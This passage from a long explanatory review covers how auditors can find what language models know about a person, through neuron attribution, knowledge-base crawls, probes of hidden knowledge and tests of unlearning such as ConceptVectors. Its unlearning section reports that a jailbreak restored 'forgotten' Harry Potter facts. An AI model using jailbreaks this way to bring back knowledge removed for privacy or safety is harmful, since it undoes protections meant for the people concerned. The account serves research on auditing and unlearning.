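By Dai's formula, A scores 0.90 − 0.87 = 0.03 and B scores 0.90 − 0.88 = 0.02. Suppose a third neuron, C, makes the model answer with a year, and switching it off lowers the probability to 0.60. C scores 0.30, so the cutoff is a fifth of that, 0.06. The search keeps C, which would help answer any question about a date. It discards A and B, which supply the fact, even though removing both would lower the probability by 0.85.

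Testing neurons in pairs would find A and B, but BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons form about 680 million pairs, and pair tests would still fail if the fact had a third copy. Retesting single neurons after each removal takes less compute. With A off, B's score rises from 0.02 to 0.82, but the auditor first needs a reason to remove A. The auditor could also switch off most of the network and check whether a small group of neurons can still produce the answer, as Shilov and colleagues did.

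Backups also make deletion harder. Neuron A can supply the fact by itself, but after a developer removes it, the model still answers "2011" with a probability of 0.87. Removing B as well could harm other knowledge, because such neuron sets also help to store different facts, according to the 2025 version of *Cracking Factual Knowledge*.

### Neurons that matter for every fact

A neuron like C can mislead anyone looking for a hub, because it appears in the results for every fact about Marwick. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports neurons of this kind in GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. The paper examines the last of the model's 12 MLP layers and identifies 27 "routing" neurons among its 3,072. Some respond to how predictable the text is, and others push the output toward common words such as "the" and "and".

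Balogh applied Dai's method to this layer with 20 prompts, whose answers included Paris, Jupiter and Au (the symbol for gold). On average, 7.3 of the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt were routing neurons, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight routing neurons were in the top 20 for 16 to 19 of the prompts each. Dai's filter for consistency across wordings would not remove such neurons, because a neuron that matters for every fact also matters for every wording of one fact.

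When Balogh set the top 20 neurons for each prompt to zero, the probability of the right answer rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, hardly changed for two, and fell for one. On average across all 20, it rose by 8 percentage points. Balogh's explanation is that the neurons favor common words, so removing them lets information brought in by attention have more influence on the answer.

This result is odd because, under Dai's formula, switching off a single neuron with a positive score should lower the answer's probability. The ranking may not have accounted for whether scores were positive or negative, or the neurons may have a different effect as a group. Either way, a high rank did not mean that the neurons held the fact.

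Balogh acknowledges that the chance figure is too low, because attribution selects influential neurons and routing neurons are influential by definition. The repeated appearance of the same neurons is stronger evidence. But the experiment covers only the last layer of one small model, and other work suggests that models retrieve facts in earlier layers. The knowledge neurons Dai found in BERT rarely overlapped for facts with different relations, so the problem may not affect every model equally.

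Other neurons serve one relation across many entities. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for them in Llama-2 7B and 13B, using 12 relations such as a company's chief executive or a person's father. They ranked neurons by how well their activity distinguished prompts about one relation from prompts about others and took the top 3,000, out of more than 800,000 in the 7B model. That total is higher than under the usual definition because they counted neurons separately in each of an MLP's weight matrices. They then set the selected neurons to zero and tested 50 facts with the same relation but different entities.

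Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Because the test facts involved new entities, the targeted neurons must affect the relation itself. If an auditor switches off a neuron and the model can no longer give Marwick's birthplace, it may also be unable to give anyone else's.

The neurons for different relations were not fully separate in their effects. Switching off the neurons for a person's sport also reduced accuracy on the position they play. In the 7B model, switching off the neurons for any of five other relations improved accuracy on people's mothers.

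The same study provides further evidence of backups. Liu and colleagues took 103 questions that the 7B model answered correctly with 1,000 neurons off but not with 3,000 off. When they switched off only the additional 2,000, the model got just 25 wrong, so for most of the questions neither group was essential while the other was working. Facts that the models still recalled with all 3,000 neurons off also tended to appear more often in a large public text collection, though the difference was statistically significant only in the 13B model. This suggests that obscure facts, like those about Marwick, may have fewer backups.

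### Testing a claimed hub

An auditor who thinks a neuron is Marwick's hub should first switch it off and ask the model about other people, including her brother Callum, and about unrelated subjects. Balogh's routing neurons would fail this test. Relation-specific neurons would also fail, as long as the questions about other people cover the same attributes as the questions about Marwick.

Switching off the same number of random neurons shows whether any disruption of that size would have caused the loss. But this comparison is too weak if the auditor picked the best candidate from half a million neurons. If an irrelevant neuron has a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing by luck, twenty random neurons will almost certainly all fail, but a search through 500,000 will return about five irrelevant neurons that pass.

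A fairer baseline runs the whole search on a made-up subject. The auditor could take one fact about each of four unrelated people, treat the facts as if they described one person, and look for the neuron that matters most for all four. If that neuron does as well as Marwick's, the search has probably found something general. The auditor should also test the candidate neuron on relations and wordings not used in the search, as Liu and colleagues did with entities.

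### From Dallas to Austin

A ranking of neurons doesn't show how they work together. Anthropic's researchers developed attribution graphs to show this by tracing the intermediate steps between a prompt and an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million features, most of which are inactive on any given prompt. A graph shows which active features mattered for one answer and how strongly each influenced the next. The method takes the model's attention patterns as given and adds error terms for the MLP output that the features fail to reproduce. The researchers then removed the less important parts of the graph and grouped related features by hand.

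In one example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to favor Austin. The graph also shows a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that operates at the same time.

The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used a representation of Texas, although the prompt never mentioned the state.

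The main limitation for an auditor is coverage. Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of the mechanism. Each graph also explains only one answer to one prompt.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that ordinary neurons can work as well as learned features. Their main test was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents", in Llama 3.1 8B. They evaluated a selected set of neurons, or circuit, with two measures:

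faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none))

completeness = (m(all but circuit) − m(none)) / (m(full model) − m(none)).

Here m is how strongly the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one, and "none" means every neuron is at its average level. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness, because it can do the task on its own, and 0 for completeness, because the remaining neurons can't.

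About 200 neurons came close to the ideal scores for both faithfulness and completeness. This is the strongest evidence here against the view that the relevant neurons are hopelessly scattered. The completeness score is especially useful for detecting a backup outside the circuit. In the example of the fine, a circuit containing only A would score well on faithfulness but badly on completeness, since B could still supply the answer.

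Arora and colleagues also got better results when they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a method that simplifies the nonlinear steps when tracing an output back to the neurons. Better attribution might therefore remove some of the inconsistency that Chen, Cao and colleagues found. But subject-verb agreement is a general skill, and a model may handle it differently from thousands of separate facts.

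The researchers also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. They found 257 neurons with high scores, after excluding 12 others by hand, and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Two of these, in layers 6 and 21, were for Texas. When the researchers suppressed both, the model named the capital of a different state.

One neuron in layer 23 was important for capitals in general. For most of 50 questions about different cities, adjusting it could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. An auditor looking for a Texas hub would have to rule this neuron out, even though it is easy to interpret and has a large effect.

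### Subjects that a question never names

The Dallas question raises a problem for early hubs such as the entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, which act at the subject's name and are nearly all in layers 0 to 5. If a question only implies its subject, the model has to identify the subject before it can retrieve facts about it, and by then the computation may have passed the layer that contains the subject's cell.

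Suppose a model is given the prompt "The designer of the Torrin valve comes from", where the answer is Leith. It identifies the designer, Ilse Marwick, at layer 8, but her cell is in layer 2. While the model predicts one token, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the identification comes too late to activate her cell. If the model writes "Ilse Marwick" before answering, the early layers can then process her name. A chatbot might therefore use the cell when it reasons in writing but not when it answers directly.

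Whether this happens depends on how early a model identifies the unnamed entity. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must identify John Lennon before answering "Yoko Ono". It found that models identify the unnamed entity in early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. The second lookup may sometimes start so late that the remaining layers don't hold the fact it needs.

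Even when a model infers a subject in an early layer, that may be too late for an entity cell. The model studied in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) switched from the first step to the second at around layer 5, and the Texas neurons in Llama were in layers 6 and 21. Layer numbers don't correspond exactly between models, but these results suggest that an inferred subject often becomes available at or after the depth where most of Qwen's entity cells act.

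Even if the timing works, the second lookup may fail because of how the model represents the entity. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) suggests that a model may represent an entity differently when it is the answer to one question than when it is the subject of another. A model that has just retrieved Marwick as the valve's designer could have a vector suited to writing her name but not to looking up her birthplace. The paper offers this as a possible reason why models often fail to combine separately learned facts unless they reason in writing.

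The model may also reach the answer without identifying her. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) used Patchscopes and found that the final answer was often easier to read from the last token's state than the intermediate entity was, even in shallow layers. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) warns that a model can sometimes guess the answer from part of the question. If the training text often mentioned the Torrin valve alongside Leith, the model could answer correctly from that association.

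An auditor could suppress Marwick's cell and ask the valve question. If the model still answers "Leith", a method from *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024) could help explain why. It takes the state at the end of the description, "the designer of the Torrin valve", and measures how strongly each layer favors the first token of the missing name. A strong signal for "Ilse" would suggest that the model identified her without using the cell. A weak signal would make a direct association between the valve and Leith more likely. In that case, the auditor could not learn from a hub for Marwick at any layer that the model can supply her birthplace.

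## Listing a model's knowledge by asking it, and what asking misses

Attribution starts from an answer the auditor already has. An auditor who wants a list of what a model knows about Ilse Marwick could instead ask it for everything, without examining its internals. Asking also works on commercial models whose weights are secret, and the answers need no decoding. An audit based on retrieval hubs is worthwhile only if it finds facts that asking misses, or finds the same facts with less effort.

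### Building a knowledge base from answers

The largest attempt so far is GPTKB, a project by researchers mostly at TU Dresden. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models available in the summer of 2025.

The researchers give the model the name of an entity and ask for all the facts it knows as triples, such as (Merlion statue, designer, Lim Nang Seng). The standard prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and it tells the model to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject. The model then picks out which answers are themselves named entities. Lim Nang Seng is one, so his name is added to a queue and the model later lists facts about him too. The statue's height, 8.6 metres, isn't a named entity, so it isn't queued. Afterwards, the researchers merge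 relations and categories whose labels mean nearly the same thing.

Hu and colleagues started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and stopped after ten layers of this process. The run took 18 days and cost $14,136 in fees. It produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities, only 43% of which appear in Wikidata.

In *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) counted 1.2 million people in a knowledge base elicited from a frontier language model. When they asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew, it replied that it didn't "know" any. Asking about one entity at a time produces much more than asking a model to describe its own knowledge.

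An automated check against web search results rated 19.5% of 1,000 random triples from the crawl false, 5% plausible and 75.5% true. When Ghosh and colleagues examined 50 triples they couldn't verify, 32 had the wrong object, often something related to the right one. For example, the model listed William McKinley as the representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district, but he had represented the 17th. Accuracy did not fall in later layers of the crawl, even though fewer of the entities there were in Wikidata.

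Ghosh and colleagues also searched for sensitive information. They found the religion of about 82,000 people and the sexual orientation of about 4,600, mostly people whose public role made it relevant, and almost no contact details. This is mildly reassuring, but they note that it does not guarantee privacy and that they did not try to extract private data. A general request for facts may not reveal information that a model has learned to withhold.

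### Repeating the crawl

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) used smaller crawls of GPT-4.1-mini to test whether such a crawl ever finishes and whether a second one gives the same list. Each crawl covered one topic: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, or the DAX 40, a German stock index. Each was run ten times with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero.

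All 30 crawls ended by themselves. But when the researchers wrote the Babylon prompt in Italian, German or French, the crawls were still running after 96 hours, mainly because they kept producing slight variations on names they already had. Crawls of three of the five open-weight models they tried also failed to finish. One of these models, Llama 4 Scout, produced 2.5 million triples about Babylon, most of them invented.

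Repeated crawls were similar in size but not in content. Only about a third of all the entities found in two Babylon crawls appeared in both. When the researchers also counted names with nearly the same meaning as matches, 58% of entities had a counterpart in the other crawl. Starting from a different entity or adding randomness hardly changed these figures. Popularity mattered more. The overlap was 0.51 for the most popular quarter of entities and 0.22 for those missing from Wikidata, so a single list is least dependable for obscure entities.

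The ten Babylon crawls produced about 11,700 triples each and 53,320 different triples in total. Only 1,160 triples appeared in all ten crawls, while 32,461 appeared in just one. On average, about 3,250 of each crawl's triples appeared in no other crawl. Some of these were rewordings, and others may have been false, since the researchers did not check accuracy. The crawls also differed in which subjects they covered. Two listed the same seven triples about the Celestial Bull, and the other eight listed none.

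Giordano and Razniewski recommend keeping only what several crawls have in common, which raised the share of entities with a counterpart from 58% to 75%. This suits a stable reference work, but in an erasure audit it could discard the facts the auditor is looking for. If Marwick's 2011 fine appears in one crawl in ten, the model can still reveal it. The auditor should keep everything that any crawl produces and then check whether it is true.

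### Telling names apart

The earlier crawls counted each spelling of a name as a separate entity, and two people with the same name as one. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) addresses both problems in a web tool, released in November 2026, that lets anyone crawl a model on a chosen topic. When a new name comes up, the tool gives a model the triple the name came from and descriptions of the most similar entities found so far. The model picks one of these entities, declares the name new, or abstains.

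In English crawls about Babylon, this reduced an average of 1,195 names to 662 entities, but it took about eight times as many model calls per triple. One of the researchers checked 61 merges and judged 78% correct, weighted by how common each kind of merge was. Most of the wrong merges combined related but distinct things, such as the German word for "sun god" and the god Shamash. The same kind of error could combine Ilse Marwick with her brother Callum and give her his birthplace. A more cautious setting made merges more accurate but left more duplicates.

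Giordano and colleagues describe what such a crawl collects as a lower bound on the model's knowledge, because a different prompt might bring out more. This is true of individual facts, but the number of triples is not a lower bound on the number of true facts. About a fifth of the triples in GPTKB v1.5 are false, and Ghosh and colleagues found that alternative names inflate its entity count by at least 2%. A correct triple about Marwick is good evidence that the model can produce that fact, unless the model could have guessed it, but a long list may still omit much of what the model knows.

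### Estimating what two lists leave out

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then make a second catch. If three-quarters of the second catch have marks, the first catch probably included about three-quarters of all the fish. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, can be applied to two lists of facts. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ facts and share m of them, the estimated total is

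N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose one run lists 30 facts about a politician, another lists 24, and 18 appear in both. The estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. The two runs listed 36 different facts between them, so about four seem to be missing.

This works only if a fact that appears in the first list is no more likely than any other to appear in the second. Language models tend to mention the same prominent facts every time, so the assumption usually fails. Suppose the model actually knows 100 facts about the politician, and each run draws on them as follows:

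| Type of fact | Facts known | Chance of being listed in a run | Expected in each run | Expected in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 30 | 80% | 24 | 19.2 |
| Obscure | 70 | 10% | 7 | 0.7 |
| All | 100 | | 31 | 19.9 |

The estimate is now 31 × 31 / 19.9, or about 48. The two runs list about 42 different facts, so the auditor would conclude that six are missing when 58 are. The prominent facts create a large overlap, which makes the search look almost complete. A fact that the model never lists in response to this prompt, perhaps because it was trained not to mention it, doesn't affect the estimate.

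The formula can give too low a total, as it did in crawls of GPT-4.1-mini. For Ereshkigal, the Mesopotamian queen of the underworld, the first crawl listed 18 triples, while the fourth and fifth each listed the same ten. The formula's estimate from those two later crawls is 10 × 10 / 10 = 10 triples, eight fewer than the first crawl listed.

The estimate can also be too high. The first two crawls listed 32 and 33 triples about King Hammurabi, with seven in common, which gives an estimate of 151. A reworded fact counts as a different fact, and invented facts, which may not recur, also reduce the overlap. An auditor would need to merge rewordings and remove false statements before using the formula. A different prompt or language for the second run might make the runs less dependent, though no two ways of asking the same model are fully independent.

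Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, make an estimate from many runs. They count how many items appeared exactly once (n₁), twice (n₂), and so on. In its simplest form, the formula for the number of new items that t times as many further queries would produce is

new items ≈ t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

If many items have appeared only once, many more have probably not appeared yet. With t = 1, the counts from the ten Babylon crawls give an estimate of roughly 26,000 new triples from ten more crawls, about half as many as the first ten found. The terms grow very quickly for larger values of t, so Li and colleagues use a version that reduces the later terms.

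Researchers asked models thousands of times to name mathematical theorems or human diseases, and checked the answers against reference sources. GPT-4o named 702 theorems, and they estimated that it knew 1,189 in total. To test their estimation method, they hid some of the responses and predicted how many new theorems these would contain. The predictions were accurate when the hidden part was up to three times the size of the visible part, but the main estimates extrapolate to 100 times as many queries. Qwen2.5-7B named 763 diseases and its estimated total was also 763, which may only mean that its answers had become repetitive.

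### Comparing a list with outside sources

Comparing a model's list with outside sources also shows what the list omits. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) used the GPTKB prompt with 20 models on 500 random subjects from Wikipedia. For each subject, they collected about 110 reference facts from its Wikipedia article and web search results. They measured precision, the share of a model's statements that these sources supported, and recall, the share of the reference facts that its list covered.

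Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, at 34.9%, while GPT-5.4 reached 26.4%. The models may never have learned some of the reference facts, so recall doesn't measure how much of their own knowledge they listed. But missing knowledge probably doesn't explain most of the omissions, since Calderon and colleagues found that frontier models encode nearly all of the Wikipedia facts they tested.

The three models tested on different kinds of subject all did worst on people. GPT-5.4 covered 13.5% of the reference facts about people and returned an empty list for 32 of the 100 people, compared with at most 16 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that it abstained deliberately, perhaps because of safety training. In the tests on Polish names, Gemma-4-12B also refused questions about people much more often than questions about cities. If an auditor asks about Marwick after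 an attempted deletion and gets an empty list, the model may be declining to answer even though it still has the facts.

More reasoning sometimes helps. When Claude Opus 4.6 used high reasoning effort instead of low, its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, and the number of empty lists fell from 90 to 15 out of 500. A combined score for precision and recall hardly changed for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Results also depended on the prompt. Llama 4 Scout did better when it first listed the relevant relations and then answered each one separately, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did better with a single request.

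The researchers also asked the models about 100 things that do not exist. GPT-5.4 produced facts for 22 of them and Llama 4 Scout for 91. An auditor therefore needs to include invented names to see how much a model makes up about someone it has never encountered.

### Facts that a model holds but doesn't recall

WikiProfile, Calderon and colleagues' benchmark, is better suited to separating facts a model lacks from facts it has but can't access. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of the benchmark's facts when they answered without reasoning first, but could supply almost all of them when given the source text leading up to the answer.

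OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, but making a model larger doesn't necessarily close this gap. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts the model did not encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Over the same range, the share it encoded but could not recall without reasoning grew to as much as 40%. An auditor who asks for answers without reasoning may therefore miss more facts in a larger model.

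When reasoning-trained models reasoned before answering, they recovered about half of the facts they had encoded but not recalled, compared with at most 20% of those they did not appear to encode. This suggests that reasoning mainly helps models retrieve what they have stored, although models may also infer a fact more easily when they encode related ones. Lucky guessing is a less likely explanation, because reasoning also made the answers more consistent across attempts. Even with reasoning, the strongest models failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

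An auditor can easily let a model reason about Marwick, but providing the source text is harder. The passages in WikiProfile are typically about 100 words long and stop just before the answer. An auditor who has a newspaper report of the fine could cut it off before the year and see whether the model supplies it. This would be a good way to check a deletion, but it is of little use for listing what the model knows, because an auditor who hasn't heard of the fine won't have the report.

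Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect from rephrasing questions in 104 comparisons of overall performance. Staufer found that models recall many facts about well-known people with some wordings but not others. These findings can both be true, because overall performance stays the same if two wordings each work for a different half of the facts. An auditor interested in one fact should therefore still try several wordings.

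### Facts that work in one direction

Models often recall a fact better in the direction in which it appeared in their training text. In WikiProfile, a direct question names the entity that comes first in the source text and asks for the one that comes later. A reverse question names the later entity and asks for the first. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse questions. Reasoning reduced this gap from nine percentage points to two.

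Researchers call this the "reversal curse", and many have taken it to mean that models learn the connection in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues think the problem is recall, because models were no worse at reverse questions when they could choose from several answers. This is reasonable, but multiple choice is a less demanding test. A weak association between two names may be enough to pick the right name from four options but not to produce it without them.

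GPTKB v1.5 contains the same asymmetry. If one person's list includes a spouse, the spouse's list should include that person in return, but only 16% of the spouse statements have such a counterpart. Some may be missing because the crawl stopped before reaching the spouse or used another form of the name. Ghosh and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing counterparts. It gave the right name in 9 cases, gave no name in 13, and invented an answer in the other 78.

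This is a serious problem for an audit based on hubs. Suppose the model learned about the Torrin valve from an article that begins, "The Torrin valve, designed by Ilse Marwick, ...". It may name Marwick when asked who designed the valve, but fail to name the valve when asked what Marwick designed. An auditor who finds a hub for Marwick and reads everything the model retrieves through it could then miss the valve. ROME edits likewise worked in only one direction.

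To find such facts, the auditor would have to examine the hubs of other entities connected to Marwick, but identifying those entities is part of the audit. A crawl works better because, once it has covered enough entities, the auditor can search its results for every triple with Marwick as the object, including one from the model's list about the valve. The crawl must first reach the valve, which may take many steps if the model rarely mentions it.

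The multiple-choice results don't show whether the model's internal state at Marwick's name contains a trace of the valve that is too weak to produce an answer. Neither Calderon and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues looked at internal states.

### Different formats for the same fact

The form of a question may also affect which parts of the network a model uses. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) compared formats such as open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false judgments, beginning with saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from different stages of its training. If all formats drew on one store of facts, a model that could recall a fact in one format should also recall it in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, the model failed in the second format at the point where it should have succeeded.

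They then searched other models for the components behind each combination of fact and format. They used an optimization procedure to look for a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that the model needed for one combination, such as an open question about a country's official language. The procedure penalized any set whose removal also affected the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.

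In OLMo-2-7B, removing the sets of components selected for official languages reduced accuracy by 29–89% of its original level in the intended format and by at most 8% elsewhere. When the researchers replaced the country's name with a placeholder, restoring only the activity of the selected components recovered 69–102% of the lost accuracy.

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that models encode the same fact differently for different tasks. If they are right, an auditor who finds a hub using open questions may learn little about which facts the model would produce in another format. But the results don't rule out a shared hub. The search penalized removals that harmed all formats, so it would tend to pass over a component that every format needs. The experiment therefore shows only that some important components are specific to one format. Entity cells, for example, could identify the subject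 for every format while later components differed.

The study also suggests that reasoning helps models recall facts by giving them access to several routes to the same fact. When the researchers removed the components for one format, reasoning recovered much of the lost performance in that format. When they removed the components for the other formats, performance fell more for answers with reasoning than for direct answers. An auditor who shows that one route no longer works should also test the model with reasoning on.

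### Knowledge visible only in internal states

A fact can also be detectable inside a model that almost never gives it as an answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They measure knowledge by how well a scoring method separates right answers from wrong ones:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

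An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as how likely it is to generate an answer or to judge that answer true. An internal score comes from a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the model's hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher K than any external one.

One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidates included two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked three of these pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. The probe ranked all eight correctly, so its K was 1.

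Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the true answer if the model had not produced it. The internal score measured more knowledge than any external score in all three models, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

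For 7.2% of questions, none of the 1,000 samples was correct and the model gave the true answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. These are the strongest cases for looking inside a model, because asking the same question again would almost certainly fail. But the researchers used only one wording of each question. The best external score came from asking the model to judge whether a given answer was true, so some of this knowledge can be accessed without a probe.

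The method would suit an auditor checking whether a developer has removed Marwick's fine from a model. The auditor knows that the year was 2011 and could see whether a probe ranks it above other years. One success could be chance, so the auditor would need to repeat the test on several deleted facts and on facts the model never learned. To list facts the auditor doesn't know, the auditor would first have to think of the right answer as a candidate. Sampling candidates from the model would not help in the 7.2% of cases where the model never produces the right answer.

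Calderon and colleagues explain hidden knowledge differently. They think a fact that seems accessible only through internal states may be one the model can recall in the right context. WikiProfile supports this in general, but it tested different facts and mostly larger models than *Inside-Out* did, and it did not use probes. A direct test would take the questions that models failed to answer correctly in 1,000 attempts in *Inside-Out* and give the same models the source text leading up to each answer. If the models then answered correctly, an auditor with the right text would not need a probe to find those facts.

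## Checking erased knowledge in the weights: the ConceptVectors test

A model that stops answering questions about a subject after an attempted deletion may still have the facts in its weights, because the attempt may only have changed how it responds. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark called ConceptVectors to check for this. The benchmark identifies individual MLP output vectors associated with one concept and measures how much they change after an attempt to remove that concept from the model.

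### How researchers score unlearning

Most tests use a forget set of questions about what the model should lose and a retain set about what it should keep. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of facts about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget some of them. They can also train a second model without the forget set and check how closely the unlearned model resembles it.

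Scores based on a model's answers can be misleading. Gradient ascent, a simple unlearning method, reverses ordinary training so that the unwanted text becomes less likely. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that repeated words such as "always" after gradient ascent, and other models that rephrased the sensitive answer. The usual metrics can count both as success. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, notes that a model may fail to generate the right answer while still giving it a high probability. A model may also infer a forgotten fact from related ones. For example, a model that has lost Ilse Marwick's birthplace might infer it from where her brother Callum grew up. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) found that tests often overstate forgetting because they ignore such inferences.

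Unlearning can also go too far. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with one that had never learned the material. Models unlearned with gradient ascent or a related method assigned the forgotten text a much lower probability than that model did. An evaluator who sees such an unnaturally low probability has reason to suspect suppression.

An early attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter seemed to succeed or fail depending on the test. The unlearning generalized well on the developers' own test, which measured how familiar the model seemed with the books. But *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that the model answered Harry Potter questions about as well as the original model, and that its internal states represented the knowledge about as well as before.

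### Finding a concept in one vector

Hong and colleagues translate an MLP neuron's output vector w into words by scoring every token t in the vocabulary:

score(t) = e(t) · w,

where e(t) is the vector that the model normally uses to score that token as the next one. If the highest-scoring tokens all relate to one concept, they call w a concept vector.

The researchers searched LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, which have 352,256 of these vectors each. After an automatic filter removed 30%, GPT-4 rated how clearly the top 200 tokens of each remaining vector described a specialized topic. The researchers then reviewed the highest-rated vectors by hand and kept those for specific concepts. They used only middle and upper layers because vectors in early layers tended to reflect grammar or broad topics.

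To confirm that a vector affected what the model knew about its concept, the researchers added random noise to the vector and asked the model ten questions about that concept, along with questions about five other concepts. They kept the vector only if the answers about its own concept changed much more than the answers about the other five. This left 105 of 130 candidates in LLaMA and 180 of 245 in OLMo, or 285 in total.

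They then applied existing unlearning methods to each concept and compared the vector's top tokens before and after:

Jaccard similarity = (tokens in both lists) / (tokens in either list).

A score of 1 means that the two lists contain the same tokens. To measure changes in behavior, the researchers used BLEU, which scores the overlap in wording between the model's new answers and its original ones, with 1 meaning identical. These are some of the results for LLaMA:

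| Method | Top tokens (Jaccard) | Answers about the concept (BLEU) | Answers about other concepts (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| DPO | 0.983 | 0.179 | 0.263 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| RMU, aimed at the vector's layer | 0.722 | 0.129 | 0.253 |
| MEMIT, maximum entropy | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with training that preserves the model's other behavior. DPO trains the model to prefer a passage about something else, and RMU disrupts the model's internal states when it processes text about the concept. MEMIT edits MLP weights, as ROME does. Needle, the researchers' own baseline, damages the one vector they have already identified.

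Gradient difference, DPO and standard RMU changed the answers a great deal but barely changed the vectors. For lists of 200 tokens, a Jaccard similarity of 0.988 means that about 199 tokens stayed the same. The results for OLMo were similar. In LLaMA, the similarity was 0.983 even when the researchers used another preference-based method to train only the MLP matrices that contain the concept vectors.

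The BLEU scores are harder to interpret because a correct answer worded differently also scores low. These methods also changed answers about other concepts nearly as much, so some of the drop probably reflects general disruption. Needle was far more selective, but it changed answers about the concept less than any other method did. Hong and colleagues suggest that other parameters also encode the concept.

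Needle also replaces the concept's vector with a much larger, mostly random one. The noise moved the average LLaMA vector by about 6.5 units, and the reported similarities imply that the original was only about a fifth that long. Whenever the neuron fires, it now adds this large vector to the residual stream, which could garble the answer even if the facts are stored elsewhere. Damaging a different concept's vector had almost no effect, but that doesn't rule this out, because such a vector would rarely be active on these questions. Setting the tested concept's vector to zero would be a cleaner test.

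### Harry Potter and Alexa

The Harry Potter vector in LLaMA belongs to neuron 10,513 in layer 20. Its top tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Herm", "wand" and "Ministry". Before unlearning, the model correctly said that Harry attends Hogwarts. After unlearning with gradient difference, it named "Watford Boarding School for Magical Children" instead. But when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around such training, the model answered "Hogwarts" again. After Needle, it produced strings of repeated letters with or without the jailbreak.

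In tests on ten concepts, unlearning with DPO lowered the average activation of the concept's neuron from 2.50 to 1.42, and one automated jailbreak raised it to 2.92. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses these vectors and jailbreaks reactivate them. However, the same type of jailbreak also raised the activation in the original model, to 4.02, so part of the increase does not come from undoing the unlearning. One of the four handwritten jailbreaks included a long Wikipedia passage about the concept, and the model could have taken the answer from that passage.

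Questions in German activated the neurons less than questions in English, even in the original model (1.51 compared with 2.50). The researchers suggest that the model partly uses different vectors in other languages. An auditor who checks only a vector found in English could therefore miss other vectors the model uses for the same knowledge.

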